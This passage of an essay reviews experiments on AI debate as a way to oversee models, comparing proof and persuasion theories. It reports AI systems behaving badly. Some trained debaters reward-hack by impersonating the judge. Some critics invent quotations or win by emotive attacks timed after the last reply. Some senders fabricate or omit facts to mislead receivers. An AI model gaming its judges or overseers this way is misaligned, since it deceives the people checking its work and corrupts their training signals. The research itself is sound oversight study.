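Most of these judges have limited evidence but unlimited ability to reason about it. The judge in feature debate may see only six facts, but it can calculate exactly what they imply. Collina and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Hossain and colleagues that finding the judge's best response to several persuaders is computationally hard in the worst case. A judge who can't follow a long argument probably can't work out every debater's strategy.

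A possible way around this problem is for the designer to do the strategic reasoning once and give the judge a rule that is easy to apply, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. For five reports, the rule is a table with five rows. Such a rule is much harder to write for debates in ordinary language. In their example of a debate about five cities, the rule may refer only to whether a city is in the Far East. The best such rule for an argument and a reply gives seven wrong verdicts, compared with three without that restriction.

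None of the models represents an obfuscated argument, but the economics of uncertain evidence offers a natural way to do so. Suppose Alice's claim is equally likely to be true or false, and if it is false, Bob finds the flaw with probability p. He can't invent a flaw, and he reports any that he finds. If Bob reports nothing, the probability that the claim is true is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − p)) = 1 / (2 − p).

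If p is 0.9, Bob's silence raises the judge's belief to 91%. If the flaw is hidden among 1,024 steps and Bob can only guess at one step, the belief stays at about 50%. The judge therefore needs to know how likely Bob was to find a flaw if there was one, which depends on the argument Alice chooses.

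## Where do the predictions differ, and what do language-model judges do?

Experimenters can test some of the differences between the proof and persuasion models without training a debater. They instruct existing language models to argue for an answer and count how often a judge picks the correct answer.

### Five questions that separate the models

| Question | Proof models | Persuasion models, rational judge | Persuasion models, credulous judge |
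|---|---|---|---|
| Does debate help a judge who lacks facts? | Only if the judge can look up the disputed fact | Yes, if the debaters hold hard evidence | Yes, if the sides are evenly matched |
| Does debate help a judge who lacks skill? | Yes, if the judge can check the last step | No | No |
| Do extra rounds help? | Yes, if the argument is too long to check at once | Only if they bring out new evidence | Only if they bring out new evidence |
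| Can one biased adviser leave the judge worse off than no advice? | No, if the judge accepts only what it can check | No, on average | Yes |
| Can free checks hurt? | Only if the answers can be wrong | No, if the debaters' statements stay the same | Yes |

The first two rows reflect what each judge lacks. The proof-model judge lacks computing power, while the Bayesian judge lacks only facts and so can't learn anything from a debate about a mathematical problem.

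If a halving debate over a million items stops after ten rounds, the judge still has about 1,000 items to check. In a disclosure game, each side could show all its evidence at once. A second round would then add nothing unless some evidence didn't fit into the first or became relevant only as a reply.

The predictions about advice and checks rest on the judge's freedom to ignore both. Suppose a judge gives an answer probability p and then learns something, s, that changes the probability to p(s). Bayesian beliefs average out to the prior, so the average of p(s) is p, and

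E[max(p(s), 1 − p(s))] ≥ max(p, 1 − p).

The right-hand side is the judge's accuracy if it keeps the answer it already favoured. The left-hand side is its accuracy if it picks the likelier answer after each possible result. New information can still turn a correct verdict into a wrong one in a single case, but a rational judge gains at least as much in other cases.

This is true even of unreliable information. Suppose a judge is 98% sure that Alice is right and looks up a claim that is true only if she is. The source gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If it contradicts her, the judge's belief should fall to

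(0.98 × 0.1) / (0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 0.84,

and the judge should still side with Alice. A judge who always followed the source would be right 90% of the time instead of 98%.

A credulous judge can lose much more to a biased adviser. If only 30% of the urns in the urn game are red, someone who always guesses yellow is right 70% of the time. A sender who has drawn 50 balls can almost always show an A, whatever the urn's colour. A judge who treated that ball as a random draw would put the chance of red at 66%, guess red nearly every time, and be right only about 30% of the time.

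If advice or a free check lowers a judge's average accuracy, the judge is neither reasoning as the rational persuasion models assume nor following a sound checking procedure. However, debaters who know that a check is coming may disclose less, as Chen and Jin found for public signals, and then even a rational judge can become less accurate. A clean test of the judge therefore has to keep the debaters' statements fixed.

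### Missing facts and missing skill

Google DeepMind's 2024 paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* was the first broad comparison. The models it tested are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 questions from each of nine tasks before four judges. In three tasks, the debaters could read and quote an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and pictures, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

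The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, without the article. It leaves out the picture task, where debate made no clear difference.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the debaters' own model | Debate better | Debate worse |

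This is close to what the persuasion models predict. Debate reliably helped judges who lacked facts, except the weakest judge, but did little for judges who lacked skill. Every judge did best when it could read the article, so the debaters were an imperfect substitute for the evidence.

The DeepMind paper also highlights a result from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where the debaters quoted from a story the judges could not see. Judges did better with the quotations alone than with both the quotations and the arguments. In that experiment, the judges seem to have benefited mainly from the hard evidence (the quotations) and to have done worse because of the cheap talk (the arguments).

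The proof models assume that the judge gets the last step right, but these judges often got it wrong. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, as Bob is supposed to do, but the judge didn't act on it. Another 12 wrong verdicts came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six of those, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer.

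Experiments with newer language models give more support to the interactive-proof models. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one language model, the proposer, solved a problem in logic, programming or mathematics. A second copy of the same model, the critic, then said whether it agreed and why. The two could exchange rebuttals before a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer explained its solution without a critic.

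Their main measure is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages the judge's score for identifying right solutions with its score for identifying wrong ones. It penalises a judge that agrees with everything. If 61% of solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Subject | Arguing model / judge | Solution only | Consultant explains | Critic's first message | Full debate |
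|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
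| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject about equally often. Elasky and colleagues then calculated plain accuracy. Debate still beat full consultancy by about 11 percentage points in both logic pairings, by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pairing on code, and by 2.5 to 5 points in two of the three mathematics pairings. The other three pairings showed no clear gain.

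However, consultancy is a weak baseline. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a full debate and 0.682 after hearing a consultant, but it scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate beat consultancy in this case because the consultant lowered the judge's score. Seeing the critic's first message clearly raised judges' scores over seeing the solution alone in four of the eight pairings, by 0.07 to 0.19, and made little difference in the other four.

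Those four gains are hard to reconcile with the assumption that a judge already knows everything that follows from the facts it has. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, and it still learned from the critic. Elasky and colleagues found two kinds of judge that didn't benefit. Some were already as good as the critic at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Others were too weak to use the criticism. They summarised the arguments instead of checking them, and when they did check, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes.

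### Checking the critic or trusting it

A critic can help a judge who checks its claims, but it can also help a judge who simply believes it because it knows more. These two explanations predict different results when the critic is wrong. A judge who checked would often notice the mistake, while one who trusted the critic would repeat it.

Elasky and colleagues report the judge's recall, which is roughly the share of solutions it classifies correctly. In the gpt-oss pairing, recall was 0.903 when the critic was right and 0.564 when it was wrong. Recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466 in the larger Qwen pairing and from 0.775 to 0.522 in the smaller one. Some of the drop occurs because the critic tends to be wrong on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably often accepting the critic's view without checking it, despite being prompted to verify the solution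 themselves.

Rubber-stamping can be rational. If a critic is right 85% of the time and the judge alone is right 70% of the time, the judge does better by following the critic. But this works only because the critic was free to agree with the proposer, which made it more like a second opinion than an opponent. The same commenter called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that it wasn't adversarial.

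The difference would matter a great deal if the critic's job were to object. About 74% of the larger Qwen model's programs were correct, so if the critic attacked every program, a judge who followed it would be right only about 26% of the time. The judge would learn nothing from the fact that the critic objected and would have to check the objection. These experiments therefore don't show how much of the gain would remain with an adversarial critic.

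### Do extra rounds help?

In the DeepMind experiments, cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. The last two columns of the table above show the same result for newer models. Rebuttals changed the score by −0.05 to +0.02, and the average change was almost zero.

This is weaker evidence against the proof models than it seems. Halving needs many rounds because nobody writes out the whole computation, but in these tests the proposer's solution was short enough for the judge to read in full. The tests were closer to cross-examination, in which Alice states every step and Bob points to one of them, which leaves little to say in later rounds. A better test would use arguments too long for the judge to read in full, such as a review of a large program.

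The persuasion models are also consistent with the lack of any gain from extra rounds. When the article was hidden, more rounds let the debaters quote more of it, but debaters presumably show their best evidence first, like Milgrom's salesman, so later quotations may have added little. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* takes this result as a mildly negative sign for debate, because pointing out flaws in the opponent's case is supposed to be one of debate's main advantages.

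Neither experiment used debaters that had learned from the judge's verdicts. The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* cautioned that rebuttals may still be valuable during training, even if they don't change the verdicts of an untrained pair.

### Advisers who make judges worse

The clearest evidence that a single biased adviser can do harm comes from human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Participants judged factual claims before and after hearing either one GPT-4o adviser or two that disagreed. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

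| Judges' views | One adviser: accuracy before and after | Debate: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 56.0% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

The judges with mainstream views would have done better to ignore the adviser. The sessions where the adviser contradicted the judge's first answer show how the harm arose.

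| Adviser's position | Sessions | Judges who switched to the adviser's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge was wrong | 83 | 74.7%, or 62 |
| Wrong, and the judge was right | 140 | 50.7%, or 71 |

Judges could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since a correct adviser persuaded them more often than a wrong one. But they were usually right to begin with, so there were more chances to mislead them than to correct them. Of the 133 times judges switched answers, they switched to the correct one only 62 times (47%). For judges with mainstream views, it was 31 of 77 (40%). A rational judge who knew these odds would have kept the original answer even if the adviser seemed convincing.

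The judges may not have known that the adviser was wrong half the time. Someone who expects an AI adviser to be right nine times out of ten has good reason to switch when it disagrees. The judge's mistake is then a false belief about the adviser, whereas the persuasion models assume that this belief is correct. AI companies train ordinary assistants to be helpful, so people may trust an adviser like this one too much.

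Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The comparison between debate and a single adviser is less secure than it appears, because the researchers chose the 51 debate participants from people who had already judged sessions with a single adviser, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection doesn't explain why the same people became more accurate during the debates. The final version of the paper extends the human study to claims about climate change and puts debate's advantage over a single adviser at 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

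Language-model judges can lose accuracy in the same way. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters had no hidden text to quote. Each judge answered before and after the exchange.

| Judge | Advice | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
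| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was statistically significant with one adviser (p = 0.041) but not with two (p = 0.068). The gains for people after debate and for GPT-5.2 were significant. The human gain is hard to interpret because the people in the debate group began below 50%, so replacing their first answers with coin tosses would also have raised their accuracy, to 50%.

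Gemma, a small model, knew the right answer 72% of the time, but after reading a debate it did no better than chance. It seems to have ignored what it knew, judged only the arguments, and found the two sides equally convincing. Gemma was in the same position as a judge who hears about a coin that nobody shows, except that it had useful knowledge to fall back on. So a second adviser doesn't guarantee that the judge will be at least as accurate as before.

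Carro and colleagues also instructed models to begin with a true or a false belief about the general topic. With a true belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% after the debate. With a false one, it fell from 13% to 8%, so the same debates pushed the two judges further apart. Other models did better. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20% when it started from false beliefs. It is unclear how much these results reflect persuasion, because a model told to hold a belief may keep defending it to follow the instruction.

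A single adviser can do harm by presenting evidence selectively or confusingly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in earlier experiments with human judges to advisers obscuring the relevant evidence. An opponent can bring that evidence back, much as two opposed parties protect the credulous judge in a disclosure game. Elasky and colleagues similarly found in their transcripts that consultants who kept explaining their solutions won far more false agreement than those who only stated them. The explanations lowered the judge's score by 0.07 to 0.11 in all three mathematics pairings.

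In the DeepMind experiments, when the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges found it about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. Rewarding a model for persuading such a judge would reinforce its mistakes along with its correct answers. In debates where one side chose its answer and the other had to oppose it, judges caught many more of the wrong choices, although they also rejected some right ones.

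### Fabrication and omission

The persuasion models also predict that an adviser will mislead by making things up when nobody can check its statements, and by leaving things out when it can't lie.

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, tested this with a game called MixTalk, in which one language model, the sender, tries to influence another, the receiver. The sender might be a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. It knows 12 or 24 facts about its case, each rated from 0 to 4. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver has a limited number of checks, and each one reduces its payoff. The receiver then estimates every fact, including those the sender didn't mention. If a fully reliable check exposes a lie, the sender loses everything it would have gained by persuasion.

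The researchers took one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver, and varied the rules.

| Rules | What the sender does | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk: statements are free and nobody can check them | Fabricates and exaggerates much more | Lowest |
| Mixed: the receiver can check some facts, at a cost | Uses some of each tactic | In between |
| Disclosure: the receiver sees the true value of anything the sender mentions | Rarely fabricates, but omits unfavourable facts | Highest |

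This agrees with the theory, and the models were not specially trained for the game. As the sender's statements became harder to check, the receiver also became more suspicious and rejected true statements more often.

However, the receivers drew weaker conclusions from silence than unravelling requires. In the version with 24 facts, senders left out between half and about three-quarters of the facts, weighted by their importance to the sender. Receivers who treated silence as bad news should have estimated the missing facts to be well below average. Mahmud and colleagues measured these estimates directly and found that those of Kimi K2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini were almost exactly average, with two of the three slightly above. With 12 facts, all five receivers were somewhat pessimistic about the missing facts.

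Full unravelling was unlikely in this game. Senders paid for every claim, so they might omit a favourable fact to save money, and they wanted the receiver to be accurate about some facts. Still, a sender who leaves out most of its case is usually hiding something. At least three receivers seem to have ignored this, much like the people who overrated silent senders in the urn experiment.

MixTalk has no opponent, so it can't show whether one would have supplied the missing facts. Its results do suggest that persuading and judging are separate skills, because the models that were best as senders tended to be poor receivers, and vice versa.

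### Free checks that hurt

In MixTalk, checks changed what the sender said. A small experiment with Meta's Llama models removed that complication and came close to the ideal test of whether free checks can hurt. The debaters argued over 106 questions about three fictional worlds, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. Only the debaters could read the page-long description of each world. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. They produced three debates per question, or 318 in all.

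The judge read a finished debate and could then ask a few yes-or-no questions of an oracle, a third model that had the description. Each question could ask only whether the description supported a specific statement. The oracle was supposed to reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The experiment used the same debates however many questions the judge was allowed, so the debaters could not adapt to that number.

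| Questions allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70-billion-parameter judge | Dishonest side wins, 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With two questions, the stronger judge got about 30 of the 318 debates wrong, compared with 6 when it couldn't check anything. It made no errors in a further test with 20 questions, but that test covered only 39 debates, too few to expect even one error without any checks.

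In the first row, the stronger judge was right 98% of the time, even though it had no information about these worlds and couldn't verify any of the debaters' claims. If the debaters had been playing optimally, those claims would have given the judge no useful information. Debaters that weren't trained to lie may do so in detectable ways, or the correct answers may have looked more convincing from the start. In the published example, the correct answer includes specific figures and the wrong one has none.

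The results in the remaining rows are inconsistent with optimal updating. In every case, the judge read the same debate plus extra information it could ignore. If it had ignored the oracle and kept its first verdict, it would have lost 1.9% of the time.

About 60% of the stronger judge's new errors began with a misleading answer from the oracle. In one debate, the honest debater said that a penalty had been paid, and the judge asked whether the text said it was paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", and the judge took this as evidence against the honest debater.

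A Bayesian judge who knew how often the oracle made such mistakes would have given the answer less weight. But the instructions encouraged judges to believe the oracle was reliable, so some of these errors may reflect correct reasoning from a false assumption. The errors show that a rational judge needs both access to its sources and an accurate view of how reliable they are. The guarantees of the proof models also depend on a reliable oracle.

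The judge made the other errors even though the oracle answered correctly. It asked about a statement from the dishonest debater, learned that it was true, and sided with that debater, although the statement was irrelevant to the question. About 80% of the weaker judge's new errors were of this kind. In these cases, the judge gave the dishonest debater credit for selected evidence.

A proof protocol would prevent this in two ways. The opponent, rather than the judge, chooses what to check, and an honest opponent has no reason to use the check on a claim that is true but irrelevant. The protocol also fixes in advance what follows from the answer. The Llama judges had to decide both what to ask and what the answer implied, and they did worse at those two tasks than at reading the debate.

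## Which model better predicts debaters that are trained to win?

Both theories describe how debaters behave once they have found the strategies that win most often. A prompted language model may be far from finding those strategies, so experiments that train debaters to win test the theories more directly.

Researchers have applied this pressure in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N versions of an argument, and a program keeps the one that a judge, or a stand-in for the judge, rates most convincing. The model's weights stay the same. In training, the results of past debates change the weights, so the model can learn tactics that it would almost never have tried at first. At least six studies have trained opposing debaters this way, the earliest in 2023.

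### Quotations from a hidden story

The first results came from debates about short stories that the judge could not read, with a program checking the debaters' quotations. In 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used best-of-N sampling and rounds of criticism and revision to produce 20 debaters of varying persuasiveness. The more persuasive debaters gained more from defending the correct answer. In debates between two copies of the same debater, judges were also more accurate when that debater was more persuasive. With the strongest debaters, language-model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

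Consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate as they became more persuasive. Optimisation helped them most when they defended wrong answers, perhaps because the underlying models could already argue well for correct ones.

These models are long out of date, but a similar contrast appeared when researchers began to train debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report that their training made judges significantly more accurate, which the first attempt, in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had not done. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, against copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two versions of a speech, and a GPT-4-Turbo judge read the debates that followed from each. The reward was the judge's confidence in the speaker's side, and training made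 the version with the higher reward more likely. They trained consultants the same way but without an opponent.

| What changed during training | Debaters | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the judge | Won 31%, then 67%, of debates against other versions | Convinced the judge 36%, then 50%, of the time |
| Judge's accuracy | Rose by 4 percentage points | No clear change |
| Words quoted from the story | Rose by 96% | Fell by 70%, though this was barely significant |

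This experiment is close to a disclosure game because its quotations are verified. Competition brought out more evidence, as the persuasion models predict. The consultants' behaviour fits a credulous judge better than a rational one. A rational judge would have taken a lack of quotations as a sign of a weak case, so consultants would have had to quote more to win.

Persuasion theory explains another difference between the two experiments, because it predicts that an adviser can do harm when the judge trusts it too much. The GPT-4-Turbo judge at first agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues corrected this by training the judge on human verdicts, and stronger consultants then did no measurable harm. In the 2024 best-of-N experiments, the judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. A judge who agrees that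 often can't be right more than 60% of the time when half the advice is wrong.

Arnesen and colleagues also measured how much of debate's advantage came from the debaters' replies to each other.

| What the judge used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two separate consultations, one for each answer, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' arguments, side by side | 75% |
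| A debate in which each side could reply | 77% |

Seven of the nine points came from considering both sides, before either could reply to the other. One-round debates were also as accurate as two-round debates. Both results favour the persuasion models over the proof models, in which debate works because replies expose errors. The other two points may not come from replies either, because the debaters and consultants had trained under different rewards.

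### Mathematics with nothing hidden

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested a judge that had all the facts but lacked skill. Alice, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Bob, the same model with a different prompt, wrote a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems alone. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to the correct answers. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob, and trained it directly on the correct answers.

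| Source of Alice's reward | Her highest accuracy on new problems | Judge's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads her solution | 72.6% | Falls steadily |
| Judge reads her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% | Stays stable for much longer |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | (no judge) |

Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's errors, a behavior called reward hacking. She inserted passages that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell.

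Similarly, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models learned to produce adversarial outputs when they were trained, with no opponent, to score well with a judge that reasons before deciding. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, so they fooled more than one judge.

Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers:

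(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The gain of two percentage points comes from four runs with debate and three without. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate was better at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The more useful result is that Alice's accuracy didn't collapse after its peak, because a developer who lacked the correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

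This result favours the proof models, because Bob helped a judge who could already see everything relevant.

However, the result depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, his critiques became much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. The proof models assume that the judge's procedure suits the problem, and this judge's procedure didn't. The persuasion models don't explain the result either. In the models of disclosure costs, penalising length can discourage a debater from showing useful evidence, but here debate needed a penalty to work. The limit can still stop Bob from explaining a subtle error, as the theory suggests.

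### Do rewards override instructions?

Both theories derive behaviour from rewards, so a debater's initial instructions should matter less as training continues. The mathematics experiment largely confirms this. Bob's default prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely later, because his reward was higher when the judge rejected Alice's answer. In another test, the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. She complied at first, in one case writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as without the instruction.

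Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycle that Irving and colleagues worried about, in which honest debaters lose the ability to catch lies. They had Alice and Bob play against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Neither side was clearly improving after about 40% of the training run, and they saw no obvious cycling. The versions were never far apart in training, so this test could have missed a slow cycle.

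### When a rebuttal helps

Letting Alice reply to Bob made no difference with the standard judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, Alice was more accurate with Bob than without him, and more accurate still when she could reply. With a reply, she was almost as accurate as she had been with the standard judge and no reply.

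This pattern fits the proof models, in which extra rounds help a judge who can't check the whole argument at once. But the debaters didn't behave as those models describe. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Alice replied with bold text, capital letters and accusations of her own. Her rebuttals may have helped mainly by making the judge doubt Bob's bluffs.

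A further experiment suggests that the main obstacle was the judge, not Bob's ability to learn his role. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers while Alice stayed fixed. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

The rules also made Bob's task harder than in the proof models, where showing that one step is false wins the debate. In this game, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. So a judge who found a flaw might still have to solve the problem.

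### A critic that wins by tone

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with open models. Qwen3-30B proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems and criticised them, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer could answer the critique, but the critic had the last word.

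The proposer's accuracy rose to between the levels reached by training with a consultant and by training on correct answers, as the researchers had expected. But in the longer version, the judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in emotive language. It often agreed with the proposer until its final turn, then attacked when the proposer could no longer reply. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, the same thing happened more slowly, and the proposer ended up about equally accurate under every training method.

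It may seem odd that the proposer improved while the judge was rejecting its correct answers. The explanation may be that training responds to differences in reward. For the proposer, the average benefit of being right is

Pr(judge accepts | right) − Pr(judge accepts | wrong).

Completeness and soundness together require the judge to accept right solutions much more often than wrong ones, but training only needs a positive difference between the two rates. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most right solutions lose, but being right still raises the chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Wells and colleagues compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem, so a judge that was equally harsh on all eight would not have distorted the training signal. Debate can therefore be useful for training even when its verdicts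 are too unreliable for checking answers afterwards.

Neither theory in its basic form predicts that emotive language will win. Feature debate comes closest because speaking last is never a disadvantage, but the last speaker has to reveal a real fact. The evidence is also preliminary, because each protocol had only one run and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts.

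### Does the critic need to improve too?

In the proof models, soundness depends on an opponent who can respond to whatever strategy the first debater adopts, so a critic that never changes should eventually become exploitable.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) tested this with best-of-N sampling on 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model scored the results.

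On the programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic removed this problem, with no detectable difference between using an ordinary critique and using the most damaging of several. Rebuttals improved accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs, where letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

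Kenton and colleagues report nearly the opposite about the critic. In preliminary runs, training Alice against a critic that didn't learn worked no better than training her without one, and sometimes worse. They conclude that both sides have to learn together.

This may be because training lets the proposer learn a trick on one question and use it on the next, while best-of-N sampling only picks the best of several solutions to each question. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did, perhaps because a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems. A fixed critic could do so too. The best-of-N test was also too imprecise to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

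### Training the judge as well

In all these experiments, the judge stayed fixed while the debaters improved. *Neural Interactive Proofs* trained the judge too, using examples with known answers. Its version of the equilibrium result for judges who commit first requires the judge to minimise its error on the hardest cases, not just its average error.

The first experiment used small neural networks. The judge had to decide whether two graphs, each with about ten points, were identical apart from their labels.

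| Protocol | Questions it can decide in theory | Did the prover's help improve the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| One prover sends one message | NP | No |
| One prover answers questions over several rounds | PSPACE | Yes, to near-perfect accuracy on matching graphs |
| Two opposed provers debate | PSPACE | No |
| Two allied provers answer questions separately | NEXP | No |

The theoretical power of a protocol didn't predict which one the networks learned to use. Complexity classes describe what the best possible strategies can achieve, regardless of how easy those strategies are to find. The successful judge could follow a simple strategy, picking a point in one graph and asking the prover for its counterpart in the other. A judge who receives only one message can't ask this question, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers.

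The second experiment was closer to the way people might use debate. GPT-4o advised GPT-4o-mini on whether Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug, met their specifications. Both models trained for eight rounds. Every protocol made the judge modestly more accurate than training it alone. The largest gains, about 11%, came when the judge questioned one prover or two allied provers.

Under debate, the judge became too reluctant to accept correct programs because the researchers selected only exchanges in which it was right as training examples. A judge that started out rejecting most programs was therefore trained mostly on correct rejections and became even more likely to reject. When the researchers then replaced some of the judge's verdicts with the right answers, every protocol improved on the hardest cases, measured by the number of programs that the judge got wrong ten times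 out of ten. Debate did particularly well on this measure.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* also reports encouraging results from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, which trained language models to play the game Anil and colleagues introduced. The helpful prover became more accurate over several rounds of training, and the verifier became harder to fool.

In both studies, trained provers and judges moved in the direction the equilibrium theory predicts, but neither result shows that they reached an equilibrium. The code experiment, for example, did not use reinforcement learning or the training methods its own theory recommends.

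### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is meant to stop obfuscated arguments from winning. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes its experiment as the first end-to-end attempt to train the protocol with reinforcement learning.

Separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, served as the prover and the estimator. Each debate concerned a possible answer to a question about a long story, which both models could read. A much stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, acted as the oracle. It checked the final subclaim several times, and the majority verdict counted.

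The estimator learned after every batch of debates by comparing its probabilities with the oracle's verdicts. The prover learned after every fifth batch. Its rewards encouraged it to find subclaims that the estimator got wrong and to break claims down in ways that led to correct answers.

The training curves suggest that the prover hardly learned anything. This is simpler than the explanation in the paper's abstract, that the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative strategies. The prover's behaviour stayed very close to the original model's, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a published transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator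 gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

Guan and Hou compare these results with the assumptions of the theory.

| The theory assumes that | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Its errors varied widely, with no steady improvement |
| Claims break down into subclaims in a stable way | Subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
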